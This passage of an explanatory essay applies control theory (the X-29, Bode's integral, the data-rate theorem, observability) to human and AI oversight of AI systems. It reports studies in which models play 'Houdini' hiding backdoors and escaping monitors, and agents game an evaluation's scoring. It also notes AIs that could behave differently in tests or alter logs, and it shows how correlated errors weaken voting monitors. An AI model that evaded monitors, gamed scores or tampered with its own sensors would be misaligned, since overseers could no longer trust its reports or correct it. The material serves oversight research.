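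Nearly all of the enlargement has to fit below a certain frequency, called the available bandwidth. Above it, engineers can rely on the loop's response to fade but not to follow the design. In theory, a designer could make the enlargement harmless by spreading it thinly over an infinite range of frequencies, but Stein points out that the loop would then have to respond precisely at all of them, which no physical loop does.

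### The X-29 and the factor of ten

Stein used the integral to explain why engineers had struggled to control the X-29. The aircraft's growth rate p reached 6 per second, and Stein put its available bandwidth Ωa at 40 radians per second, or about six cycles per second. The design called for good performance up to a frequency Ω1 of 3 radians per second, or about one cycle every two seconds.

To keep the peak low, Stein assumed a sensitivity that rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω1, stays at its maximum M up to Ωa and equals 1 above that. Bode's integral then becomes

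Ω1·(ln M − 1) + (Ωa − Ω1)·ln M = π·p

and solving it for M gives

M = e^((π·p + Ω1)/Ωa) = e^((18.8 + 3)/40) ≈ 1.7

The controller therefore had to amplify disturbances at some frequencies by a factor of at least 1.7. For a stable aircraft with the same bandwidth and performance, the minimum would be 1.08.

A peak of 1.7 left little room for error. The usual military standard required a loop to tolerate an extra lag of 45 degrees, or an eighth of a cycle, but a loop with a realistic version of Stein's curve could tolerate only 35. Several design teams used advanced mathematical methods to look for a better controller, and agreed only after heated argument that the limits were real. The X-29 flew under an exemption from the standard.

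Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate, p. A cycle at that frequency lasts 2π/(10·p), or about 0.9 doubling times. If a deviation doubles every six months, the loop must be able to follow changes that rise and fall again within five and a half months, or within 54 minutes if the deviation doubles every hour.

The table applies Stein's formula to loops with less bandwidth, assuming that overseers want good performance up to a frequency of p/2, as in the X-29 example.

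| Available bandwidth, as a multiple of p | Shortest cycle the loop can follow, if a deviation doubles every six months | Lowest possible peak sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 months | 1.4 |
| 6.7 (the X-29) | 8.2 months | 1.7 |
| 5 | 11 months | 2.1 |
| 3 | 18 months | 3.4 |
| 2 | 27 months | 6.2 |
| 1 | 54 months | 38 |

The lowest possible peak grows exponentially with the ratio of p to the bandwidth, so a loop with a comfortable margin can become unusable fairly suddenly. If p doubles every year, as in the earlier example of a rising growth rate, a fixed bandwidth that starts at ten times p is 2.5 times p after two years, and the lowest possible peak rises from 1.4 to 4.3.

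Short sticks are hard to balance for the same reason. Stein estimates that people balancing a stick can respond reliably to changes of up to about two cycles per second. The lowest possible peak is then about 2.2 for an idealized one-metre stick and 4.8 for a 25-centimetre one.

### What NASA found when it checked

In 2025, Grauer re-examined the X-29 for NASA in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, using detailed models of the aircraft and its controllers. Bode's integral held to every decimal place shown. Stein's available bandwidth of 40 was also about right, but his reasons for it were wrong.

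Grauer found that the main limit on bandwidth came from the actuators that moved the control surfaces. Stein had attributed the limit mainly to the bending of the fuselage and the speed of the computers, but the structure began to bend only at around 70 radians per second, and the computers were fast enough. The actuators held the basic loop to about 25 radians per second. Sensors and filters lowered this to 16, and a control law that also responded to trends raised it to 40. The available bandwidth therefore depended on the control law as well as the hardware, although Stein had described it as a property of the hardware alone.

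Before the control law existed, an engineer would probably have estimated the bandwidth from the actuators as 20 radians per second. The formula would then have given a peak of 3.0 instead of 1.7. The peak also depended on the controller. In Grauer's models, at nearly equal growth rates of about 5 per second, it was 2.7 with the normal digital controller and 2.0 with the analogue backup.

Grauer also tried the formula on the X-59, an aircraft that NASA and Lockheed Martin are developing for quieter supersonic flight. Bandwidth estimates based on the hardware made the controller look more robust than the detailed models did, though direct checks found its safety margins acceptable. Grauer concluded that Stein's analysis offers useful insight but is too imprecise for designing a controller.

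These errors arose with aircraft whose equations engineers knew well, and the X-29 had made 374 test flights. Nobody has comparable equations for AI oversight or has measured how fast deviations grow or how much bandwidth is available. Like the 2/p bound on delay, Bode's theorem covers only fixed, linear controllers, not human institutions. A calculated peak sensitivity for AI oversight would therefore mean very little. The analogy is more useful for showing what to measure, which is the fastest change the whole loop can follow compared with how fast a deviation grows.

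Grauer's results are also mildly encouraging, because the X-29's designers got a faster loop from the same actuators by responding to trends. Overseers could likewise tighten restrictions when incidents begin to rise, before the total passes a threshold. They may not need especially fast computers. The X-29 updated each control law about six times per cycle at the available bandwidth, which Grauer considered sufficient. At about six updates per cycle, a loop that met Stein's rule would need to measure and correct about every 26 days if deviations doubled every six months, and about every nine minutes if they doubled every hour.

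### One bit per doubling time

A fast response helps overseers little if they don't know which way the plant has moved. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum amount of information they need. If overseers know the deviation x only to within an interval of width 1, that interval grows to width 2 after one doubling time. One yes-or-no answer about which half contains x brings it back to 1. With fewer than one answer per doubling time, their uncertainty grows without limit.

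The minimum is therefore one bit per doubling time for each unstable direction. If the directions have doubling times T₁, T₂ and so on, the rate R at which information arrives must satisfy

R > 1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + …

In *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, Kawan and Yüksel (2019) explain the idea with a counting argument. A controller with n bits of information can distinguish at most 2ⁿ states, so it can choose among at most 2ⁿ corrections. The faster the possible states spread out, the more corrections the controller needs to bring them all back.

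Stable directions add nothing to the minimum information rate. A plant with a billion stable directions and one unstable direction that doubles every six months needs only a little more than two bits a year. Three unstable directions that double every six months, every three months and every month need more than 18 bits a year in total.

Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, give an example in which a crude sensor is enough to keep an unstable system within bounds. At each step, the deviation grows by half and an unpredictable disturbance moves it by up to 0.5 in either direction. The sensor reports only whether the deviation is positive, and the controller pushes it by 1.5 the other way. If the deviation starts between −2 and 2, it provably never leaves that range.

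This is good news for overseers, but Kawan and Yüksel point out that the simple formula carries over to nonlinear systems near an equilibrium. They add that a linear approximation barely helps to control such systems far from it. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) uses the theorem only to motivate its work on a simulated walker. It warns that a system can remain predictable while following the wrong path after a fault, so low uncertainty about what a system will do next does not mean it is under control.

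### When reports are unreliable

The simplest form of the theorem also assumes that every message arrives correctly. Information theorists usually describe an unreliable channel by its capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information with few errors if the receiver can wait long enough. Sahai and Mitter show that capacity isn't enough to judge a channel used for control, because a controller can't wait that long.

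In their counterexample, the deviation x again grows by half at each step. Each message gives the exact value of x, so the controller can cancel everything except the latest disturbance. But each message has a 50% chance of being lost. The channel's capacity is infinite, because an exact number can contain any amount of information, but the average of x² still grows without limit. Each extra missed message makes a run of misses half as likely but multiplies x² by 2.25, and 0.5 × 2.25 is more than 1. The average size of x stays bounded, because 0.5 × 1.5 is less than 1. Whether the channel is good enough therefore depends on how much large deviations matter.

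Sahai and Mitter replace ordinary capacity with "anytime capacity". This is the highest rate at which a channel can deliver information while the chance of a remaining error about the past keeps falling exponentially. If x grows by a factor λ at each step, keeping the average of |x|^η bounded requires log₂ λ bits per step, and the chance of error has to fall at least as fast as

2^(−η·d·log₂ λ)

where d is the number of steps since the information was sent. For x², so that η is 2, the chance that overseers are still wrong about something must fall to a quarter with every doubling time that passes.

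Suppose that overseers run one check per doubling time, and that each check either misses the deviation or lets them remove it completely. The average deviation stays bounded only if checks miss less than half the time, and the average of x² only if they miss less than a quarter of the time. With two checks per doubling time, these limits rise to 71% and 50%. Frequent checks can therefore make up for unreliable ones, but only if the misses are independent, because repeating a check doesn't help when the monitor always overlooks the same kind of fault.

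The second part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* covers systems that are unstable in several directions. Each direction has its own minimum information rate and required reliability, so overseers need more information, and more reliable information, about the problems that grow fastest.

Sahai and Mitter also compare a controller with an observer who watches a system that someone else has stabilized. Even if half of the observer's messages are lost, their average squared error stays bounded, because a wrong estimate doesn't affect what the system does next. A controller's wrong estimate leads to a wrong correction, and the resulting error grows. By analogy, reports accurate enough for an annual audit of AI agents may not be reliable enough for controlling them.

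### Requisite variety, and which bits matter

Ashby's law of requisite variety seems much less encouraging for oversight than the data-rate theorem. In the law's simplest form, a regulator answers each disturbance with one response from a fixed list, and under any given response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. If there are 100 disturbances and 10 responses, each outcome can result from at most 10 disturbances, so at least 10 outcomes remain possible. To produce the same outcome every time, the regulator needs 100 responses.

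Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply this law to companies that run large numbers of AI agents. The variety of the agents' behaviour grows very quickly with the number of agents and tools, while a person's capacity stays the same. They conclude that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially", and they propose that companies should deploy agents only if

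V_human × G ≥ V_agents

at the busiest times. V stands for variety, and G is the factor by which automated sorting, summaries and AI assistance multiply what people can handle.

The mathematics proves less than they claim. They also state the law in terms of entropy, which measures variety in bits, and require the entropy of the oversight system to be at least as large as the information it shares with the agents' behaviour. Every overseer, however weak, meets this condition, because two things can't share more information than either contains. The inequality with G can fail, but its terms have no agreed unit, and whether it fails depends on how much of the agents' behaviour needs a separate response.

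The data-rate theorem and Ashby's law are compatible counting arguments, but they make different assumptions about knowing which bits matter. The data-rate theorem in its usual form assumes that something has already measured the state, so the message can contain only the bits the controller needs. Ashby's law assumes that each disturbance in the count needs its own response. A thermostat can ignore most day-to-day differences in the weather, because only the room's temperature matters and the same heater offsets them all.

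Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day. Overseers can ignore almost everything else if someone can correctly tell from these actions whether x is rising or falling. But if nobody knows in advance which actions matter, someone may have to inspect a large share of them to find out.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, extend the theorem to this earlier step. They drop the assumption of perfect measurement and prove that the observations themselves must carry information about the unstable part of the state at the same minimum rate or higher. If they don't, no later analysis can make up for it. A terabyte of agent logs could therefore be less useful to overseers than one well-chosen test. The proof covers linear systems, so it applies to AI only by analogy, but it does show why the volume of monitoring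 data is a poor measure of oversight.

### How much people can review

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They say effective overseers need training, enough time, clear responsibilities, information about the system's faults and uncertainty, and the power to intervene. In a hospital's fast loop, for example, a radiologist might correct an AI system's report on one patient. In the slow loop, developers might look for errors across many reports and retrain the system, and a compliance officer might require them to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organization creates an illusion of control if it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

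Programming agents show how well people meet these conditions in practice, because many ask for permission before they run a command or open a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of such requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. But an answer that is "yes" 97% of the time carries at most 0.19 bits of information, compared with 0.96 bits for the answer to a plan. Users may therefore steer an agent much more effectively by judging a few plans than many single commands.

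An experiment gives more direct evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers blocked only 13.6% of these commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

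Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify asking users for permission less often. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. Still, the drop over a session suggests that people can't make up for missed problems just by checking more. In the illustration with independent misses, reviewers who caught 13.6% of problems would need at least five checks per doubling time to keep the average deviation bounded, and reviewers who caught 5% would need at least 14. The extra checks could lower the catch rate from 13.6% toward 5%.

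In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they supervise programming agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. For individual types of action, the share who did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Only 20% kept or checked logs of what their agents did.

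Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% against 43%). Those who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review actions less closely, and they didn't compensate with more safeguards. The survey relied on volunteers' self-reports and can't show what caused these patterns, but it suggests that the developers who delegate the most may also correct their agents the least.

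One reason may be that supervision is tiring. Although 83% of the developers found that agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. They found it hardest to understand code they had not written, keep track of changes, and judge whether the results were correct and complete. A prompt alone does little to help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that showing people a permission request does not ensure that they understand it or consider its consequences.

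Of the developers Wu and colleagues asked, 57% said they supervise agents by watching them and stepping in when something goes wrong. A summary on jc-aiwiki of an Anthropic study from February 2026 suggests that this becomes more common with experience. Automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users of the company's programming agent to more than 40% among those with at least 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent and typically lasts about 45 seconds. Experienced users may be using their limited attention more wisely, but an interruption helps only if it comes before the agent does something irreversible.

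Developers also seem to intervene more often to keep the work on track than to prevent damage. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% cited a misunderstood task or a wrong direction as a reason for intervening, while only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Agents may misunderstand tasks much more often than they attempt something dangerous. However, a supervisor who is good at noticing misunderstandings is not necessarily good at noticing dangerous actions.

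People may also become less able to review. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI erodes the critical thinking that oversight depends on, and that current agents leave nearly all oversight to users without giving them the tools for it. They want developers to give the needs of overseers the same importance as the capability of agents, and to design agents so that people keep practising their judgement.

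When Wu and colleagues asked the surveyed developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers similarly called for firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. Of these, reversibility would help most with overseers' limited speed, because they could correct a harmful action after it happened, provided they noticed it before its effects spread.

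## Using AI systems to oversee stronger AI systems

Some developers want AI to make the corrections that people are too slow to make. The X-29 had a similar arrangement. Its computers calculated new commands for the control surfaces 80 times a second, while the pilot chose where to fly. Engineers call the computers' part the inner loop and the pilot's part the outer loop. The inner loop makes the aircraft behave like a stable one, so the pilot can respond at human speed.

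In the matching proposal for AI, trusted AI systems run the fast loop. They watch other AI systems and block harmful actions within seconds or minutes. People run the slow loop by setting goals and limits, reviewing results and replacing overseers that make mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this human role as "over the loop". People "in the loop" approve every decision, and people "on the loop" watch and step in when something looks wrong. The book says people cannot approve every action an agent takes on a long task, but it recommends keeping them in the loop for high-stakes decisions. People over the loop can supervise far more activity, but they learn of harm to individuals late.

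A person can work in both loops. In the example by Gaube and colleagues, the radiologist also provides information for the outer loop by reporting a pattern of errors.

A flight computer has no goals, and engineers can test it against equations they know. An AI system clever enough to follow everything a very capable AI does may be as hard to trust as the AI it oversees. The proposal therefore usually relies on weaker AI systems that people have better reason to trust. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems more capable than the supervisor.

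### Four games between guards and escape artists

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) provides the most direct measurements. Language models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to defeat the Guard.

| Game | Guard | Houdini | Predicted Guard success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote on who the secret Mafia member is | One player hides that role and eliminates villagers | 13.5% |
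| Debate | A judge decides which of two answers is right | Two debaters argue for opposite answers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for hidden behaviour in a program | A programmer hides a flaw that the usual tests miss | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to contain a company's AI for five simulated months | The AI tries to win trust and escape | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues measured the capability gap with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard has a rating E_G in a game and the Houdini has E_H, then

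chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings in every game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. For general capability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A 400-point gap in these ratings means the stronger model would win about ten votes out of eleven. They then fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with general capability, and used the lines to predict the success rates in the table.

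The 51.7% for Debate is barely better than chance, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins, so 10% is better than chance but far too low for a safety system.

The lines also differed between games. General capability helped Guards more than Houdinis in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but helped Houdinis more in Backdoor Code. More capable Houdinis wrote working backdoors more often in that game, but didn't hide them any better. Even the strongest Houdinis won barely more than half their games against the weakest Guards, so the predicted 10% must refer to Houdinis stronger than any in the experiment.

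The predictions assume that skill keeps rising along these lines. In a simple counting game that Engels and colleagues also tested, skill stopped rising once models had found the best strategy. A similar ceiling for attackers would make the predictions too pessimistic. The games are also artificial. The models deceived because their instructions told them to, and in Wargames they only described an escape, and a third model decided whether it had worked. That third model repeatedly invented the same scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, as a target for manipulation.

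### What repeated steps do to the chance of success

A weak overseer may do better with several small steps than with one large one. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the total chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

P = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

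Smaller steps raise each factor but add more factors. The table applies the equations of Engels and colleagues to a hypothetical case in which the final system is 500 points more capable than the first overseer, and both sides gain equally from general capability. The columns differ in how often a Guard is assumed to beat an equally capable Houdini.

| Steps | Guard wins 76% of equal games | Guard wins 91% | Guard wins 99% |
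|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 36% | 85% |
| 2 | 18% | 49% | 92% |
| 3 | 16% | 50% | 93% |
| 4 | 14% | 47% | 92% |

Extra steps help somewhat in this case, but the Guard's advantage when the two sides are equally capable matters much more. Engels and colleagues found other cases where extra steps raised the overall chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. When the Guard was at a disadvantage against an equally capable opponent, a single step appeared to be best. The predictions in the games table already use the best number of steps for each game.

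If developers have to repeat the whole process regularly, and each repetition has a failure chance of q, the chance of never failing falls exponentially, to (1 − q)ⁿ after n repetitions. Engels and colleagues define the "control half-life" as the time until this chance reaches one half. For a process repeated every six months, the half-life is about 3.3 years if q is 10% and about 34 years if q is 1%.

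This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that overseers lose control permanently after one failure. But people who balance sticks constantly make small errors and recover. If overseers could notice and repair half of the failures, q would fall from 10% to 5% and the half-life would double to almost seven years. The half-life therefore depends heavily on whether a failed check leaves the system inside the recoverable region.

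### Newer results with critics and debates

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when help from a stronger AI improves a weaker judge. AI judges decided whether a stronger model had correctly solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle. The stronger model either defended its answer alone or faced a critic that could object. In three of five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a scale that weights recognizing right and wrong answers equally. Most of the gain came from the judge endorsing fewer wrong answers.

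The critic made no difference in the other two pairs. It was no better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and the judge checked far less for itself once it could read the critic's opinion. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a single critique may be enough. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but developers could check beforehand whether a critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

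*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% but worsened two stronger judges' results by 3.7% and 2.8%.

Debate may help people more reliably than it helps weaker AI systems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing both debaters. People who read a debate and judged alone improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while people who questioned a single AI adviser did not improve. The starting score was low partly because about half the participants held a false belief about the topic. Even after the debate, those who read it scored only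 slightly above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could have been chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These results suggest that debate is better used to inform people in the slow loop than to automate the fast loop.

### A controller that must not fail

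A fast loop run by AI also has to keep working. A pilot may still be able to fly a stable aircraft after its controller fails, but Stein says the pilot of an unstable one must eject or die.

According to Stein, even the best electronic equipment fails once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, so engineers install several copies of the controller, called channels, and let them vote. A system needs 2f + 1 channels to survive f failures, because the f + 1 working channels can then outvote the f failed ones. It therefore needs three channels to survive one failure and five to survive two. If each of three channels fails once in 1,000 hours, independently, the chance that two or more fail in the same hour is about three in a million. Four channels can survive two failures if engineers isolate the first faulty channel before the second fails.

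Voting doesn't help against a fault that all channels share, because they all give the same wrong answer. Stein calls this a "generic fault", and the usual cause is an undiscovered design error. The X-29 therefore had three digital channels and three analogue backups with much simpler control laws. The Space Shuttle had four identical digital channels and a fifth of a different design. For the Airbus A320, different teams wrote software in different programming languages for two brands of processor. Different designs make generic faults less likely, but they make voting harder because working channels no longer give identical outputs.

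### Three monitors, with and without shared faults

Suppose that three AI monitors each miss 8% of harmful actions, and that the system blocks an action if at least two of them object. If their errors are independent, a harmful action gets through with probability

3 × 0.08² × 0.92 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.018

so the vote reduces misses from 8% to 1.8%. Now suppose that the monitors share some weaknesses. In 56% of cases they all react alike, with the same 8% chance of missing the action, and in the rest they err independently. Any two monitors then have an error correlation of 0.56, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones.

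| Harmful actions missed by | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 8% | 8% |
| A majority of three | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| A majority of five | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| All three | 0.05% | 4.5% |

In the correlated case, adding monitors cannot bring the miss rate below about 4.5%. Blocking an action whenever any one of the three monitors flags it would not bring the rate below that either, and would cause more false alarms.

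The figures of 8% and 0.56 come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which answer was better in 400 pairs. The models come from different companies and were wrong 8% of the time on average, but they erred on the same pairs 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was wrong 6.7% of the time, only slightly better than the average single judge. The task was comparing answers, not catching harmful actions, so the errors of real monitors could be more or less correlated.

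### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models from different companies.

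*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes even after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes like their own, even when accuracy is equal. An AI overseer may therefore be most lenient with the systems whose faults it shares. If both trends continue, voting among models will protect overseers less as models improve.

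Statisticians can express the loss as an effective number of independent votes,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ and can't exceed it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

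Other panels show similar losses. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 judges labelling products for online shops were worth only 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still did better than any single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

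Adding votes from the same model helps least. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in panels that repeated a single Qwen3 model. For one such model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

### What diversity gains

Diverse models can recover part of the loss, much as the X-29's analogue backups protected it against errors in its digital channels. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five much weaker ones that anyone can download. The weaker models made different mistakes, so the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. On general questions, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the six leading models and 93.3% for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok. But on safety questions, the mixed panel was the most accurate, with 71.3%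 against 68.0% for those three.

Adding a weak judge therefore helps only if its different errors make up for its lower accuracy. Developers may also need to measure diversity directly, because models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the outputs of 38 models to estimate how much the processes that generate them differ. Panels of models chosen for this difference agreed on the same wrong answer less often than other equally capable panels, and their votes were more accurate.

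How judges combine their opinions also matters, because discussion can pressure them to conform, while independent votes avoid that pressure. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, panels of seven judges drawn from five AI models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, but panels of seven copies of one model did not improve. In groups of three copies, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one who alone held the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Requiring the copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

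### Setting the target and checking the checkers

Even if AI systems ran the whole fast loop, people would still have to set its target by deciding what counts as harm, how many false alarms to accept and when to stop a system. An error in these instructions acts as a generic fault because it reaches every monitor, however different the models are, just as a wrong destination entered by a pilot reaches all three of a plane's flight computers.

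People would also have to check the overseers against examples whose correct answers they know. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to estimate how accurate the judges are and which errors they share, and choosing a voting method before applying it to new cases. A small set can reveal common failures but can't rule out rare ones. To be 95% confident that a panel misses fewer than one harmful action in 1,000, people would need about 3,000 representative tests with no misses. Kohli cites a theorem by Dorner and colleagues (2025) showing that if an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, using it can't cut the number of trusted answers needed by more than half, even with statistical correction.

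AI can also do some of the research on oversight. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 in five. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

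The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main human task is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. Anthropic cites a related argument by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automated researchers are more dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets their errors through.

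These checks also have a time limit. Suppose the share of harmful actions that every monitor misses doubles every six months as the supervised systems improve. By analogy with the simplest delay limit, people would have less than nine months to find each new weakness and correct the monitors. That is much easier than responding within minutes, but people would need trusted answers for tasks they may no longer be able to judge.

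## What overseers can and cannot observe

Each loop described so far corrects what its sensors detect, whether people or AI systems run it. If no sensor detects a growing deviation, a faster or stronger controller doesn't help.

### A deviation that no sensor shows

Suppose that a plant has two deviations and one sensor, whose reading is y:

dx₁/dt = −a·x₁ + u₁

dx₂/dt = p·x₂ + u₂

y = x₁

By analogy, x₁ could represent a model's misbehaviour in work that monitors record, and x₂ its misbehaviour in work that nobody records. Recorded misbehaviour fades by itself at rate a, while unrecorded misbehaviour doubles every six months. The overseers can correct both, through u₁ and u₂, but they see only y.

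If x₂ starts at 0 in one case and at 0.01 in another, the sensor gives the same readings in both, so any controller that relies on it makes the same corrections. The difference between the two cases therefore grows as if nobody had intervened, reaching 1 after 40 months and about 100 after 80. At most one of them can stay near the set-point, so no controller can stabilize the plant. Unlike the earlier limits on delay, this argument also covers controllers that are nonlinear or change over time.

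Engineers call a plant observable if someone who knows its equations and the corrections can work out its whole state from a series of sensor readings. Not every variable needs its own sensor. If the unrecorded misbehaviour spilled over into recorded work, so that dx₁/dt had an extra term c·x₂, the overseers could calculate it from the trend in their readings:

x₂ = (dx₁/dt + a·x₁ − u₁) / c

People who balance a stick do something similar when they judge how fast it is turning from how its angle changes.

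Stabilizing a plant requires less than full observability. A plant is detectable if every part of its state that the sensors miss shrinks by itself. If x₂ halved every six months instead of doubling, an unseen value of 1 would fall to about 0.06 in two years, and the overseers could ignore it. A linear plant without delay or limits on force can provably be stabilized if it is detectable and the actuators can influence every direction that does not shrink by itself.

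Overseers therefore have to observe every kind of drift that grows, but they don't have to understand everything about an AI system, which supports Millidge's idea of simple controllers. However, nobody has listed the ways AI systems can drift, let alone shown which of them grow.

The closest term to observability in AI research is monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, defines it as the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. In control engineering, observability is a yes-or-no property, but in practice the state of an observable system can still be very hard to estimate.

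### Looking too low on the stick

Stick balancing shows how much a poor view can cost. As the section on delay explained, a delay τ forces any fixed linear controller to enlarge measurement errors by at least e^(p·τ) at the worst frequency. Leong and Doyle prove that this minimum is higher for a person who watches a point below the top of an idealized stick, with their peripheral vision blocked. It is then multiplied by

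(p + q) / |p − q|

where q depends on the point watched. If the stick is much lighter than the arm, q is √(g/d), where d is the distance from that point to the top. At some swing frequencies, a low point stays nearly still while the rest of the stick moves, so the person gets little warning. The table is for a one-metre stick and a delay of 0.3 seconds.

| Point watched | q | Multiplier | Minimum enlargement of errors |
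|---|---|---|---|
| Top | no such limit | 1 | 2.6 |
| 11 cm below the top | 3p | 2 | 5.1 |
| 19 cm below the top | 2.3p | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| 69 cm below the top | 1.2p | 11 | 28 |
| Bottom | p | infinite | infinite |

By this measure, watching a point 19 centimetres below the top of the stick is as bad as using a stick a quarter as long. Someone who watches only the bottom sees their own hand but not the stick's lean, so the system is no longer detectable.

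The quantity q is also the unstable zero from the section on delay. At q = 1.2p, the longest delay margin that a fixed linear controller can achieve is a sixth as long as for someone watching the top. Overseers with a poor view therefore have to respond faster as well as more carefully.

Leong and Doyle draw the practical lesson that people can make a task easier by choosing where to look. By analogy, this is another reason for overseers to prefer one well-chosen test to a large volume of logs.

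### When some readings may be false

An AI system might also influence its own sensors, for example by behaving differently in tests or altering logs. Engineers have studied the same problem in power grids and other systems where an attacker may take over some of the sensors. The main result is in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012). If an attacker may control any s sensors, and nobody knows which, the overseers can recover the system's state only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

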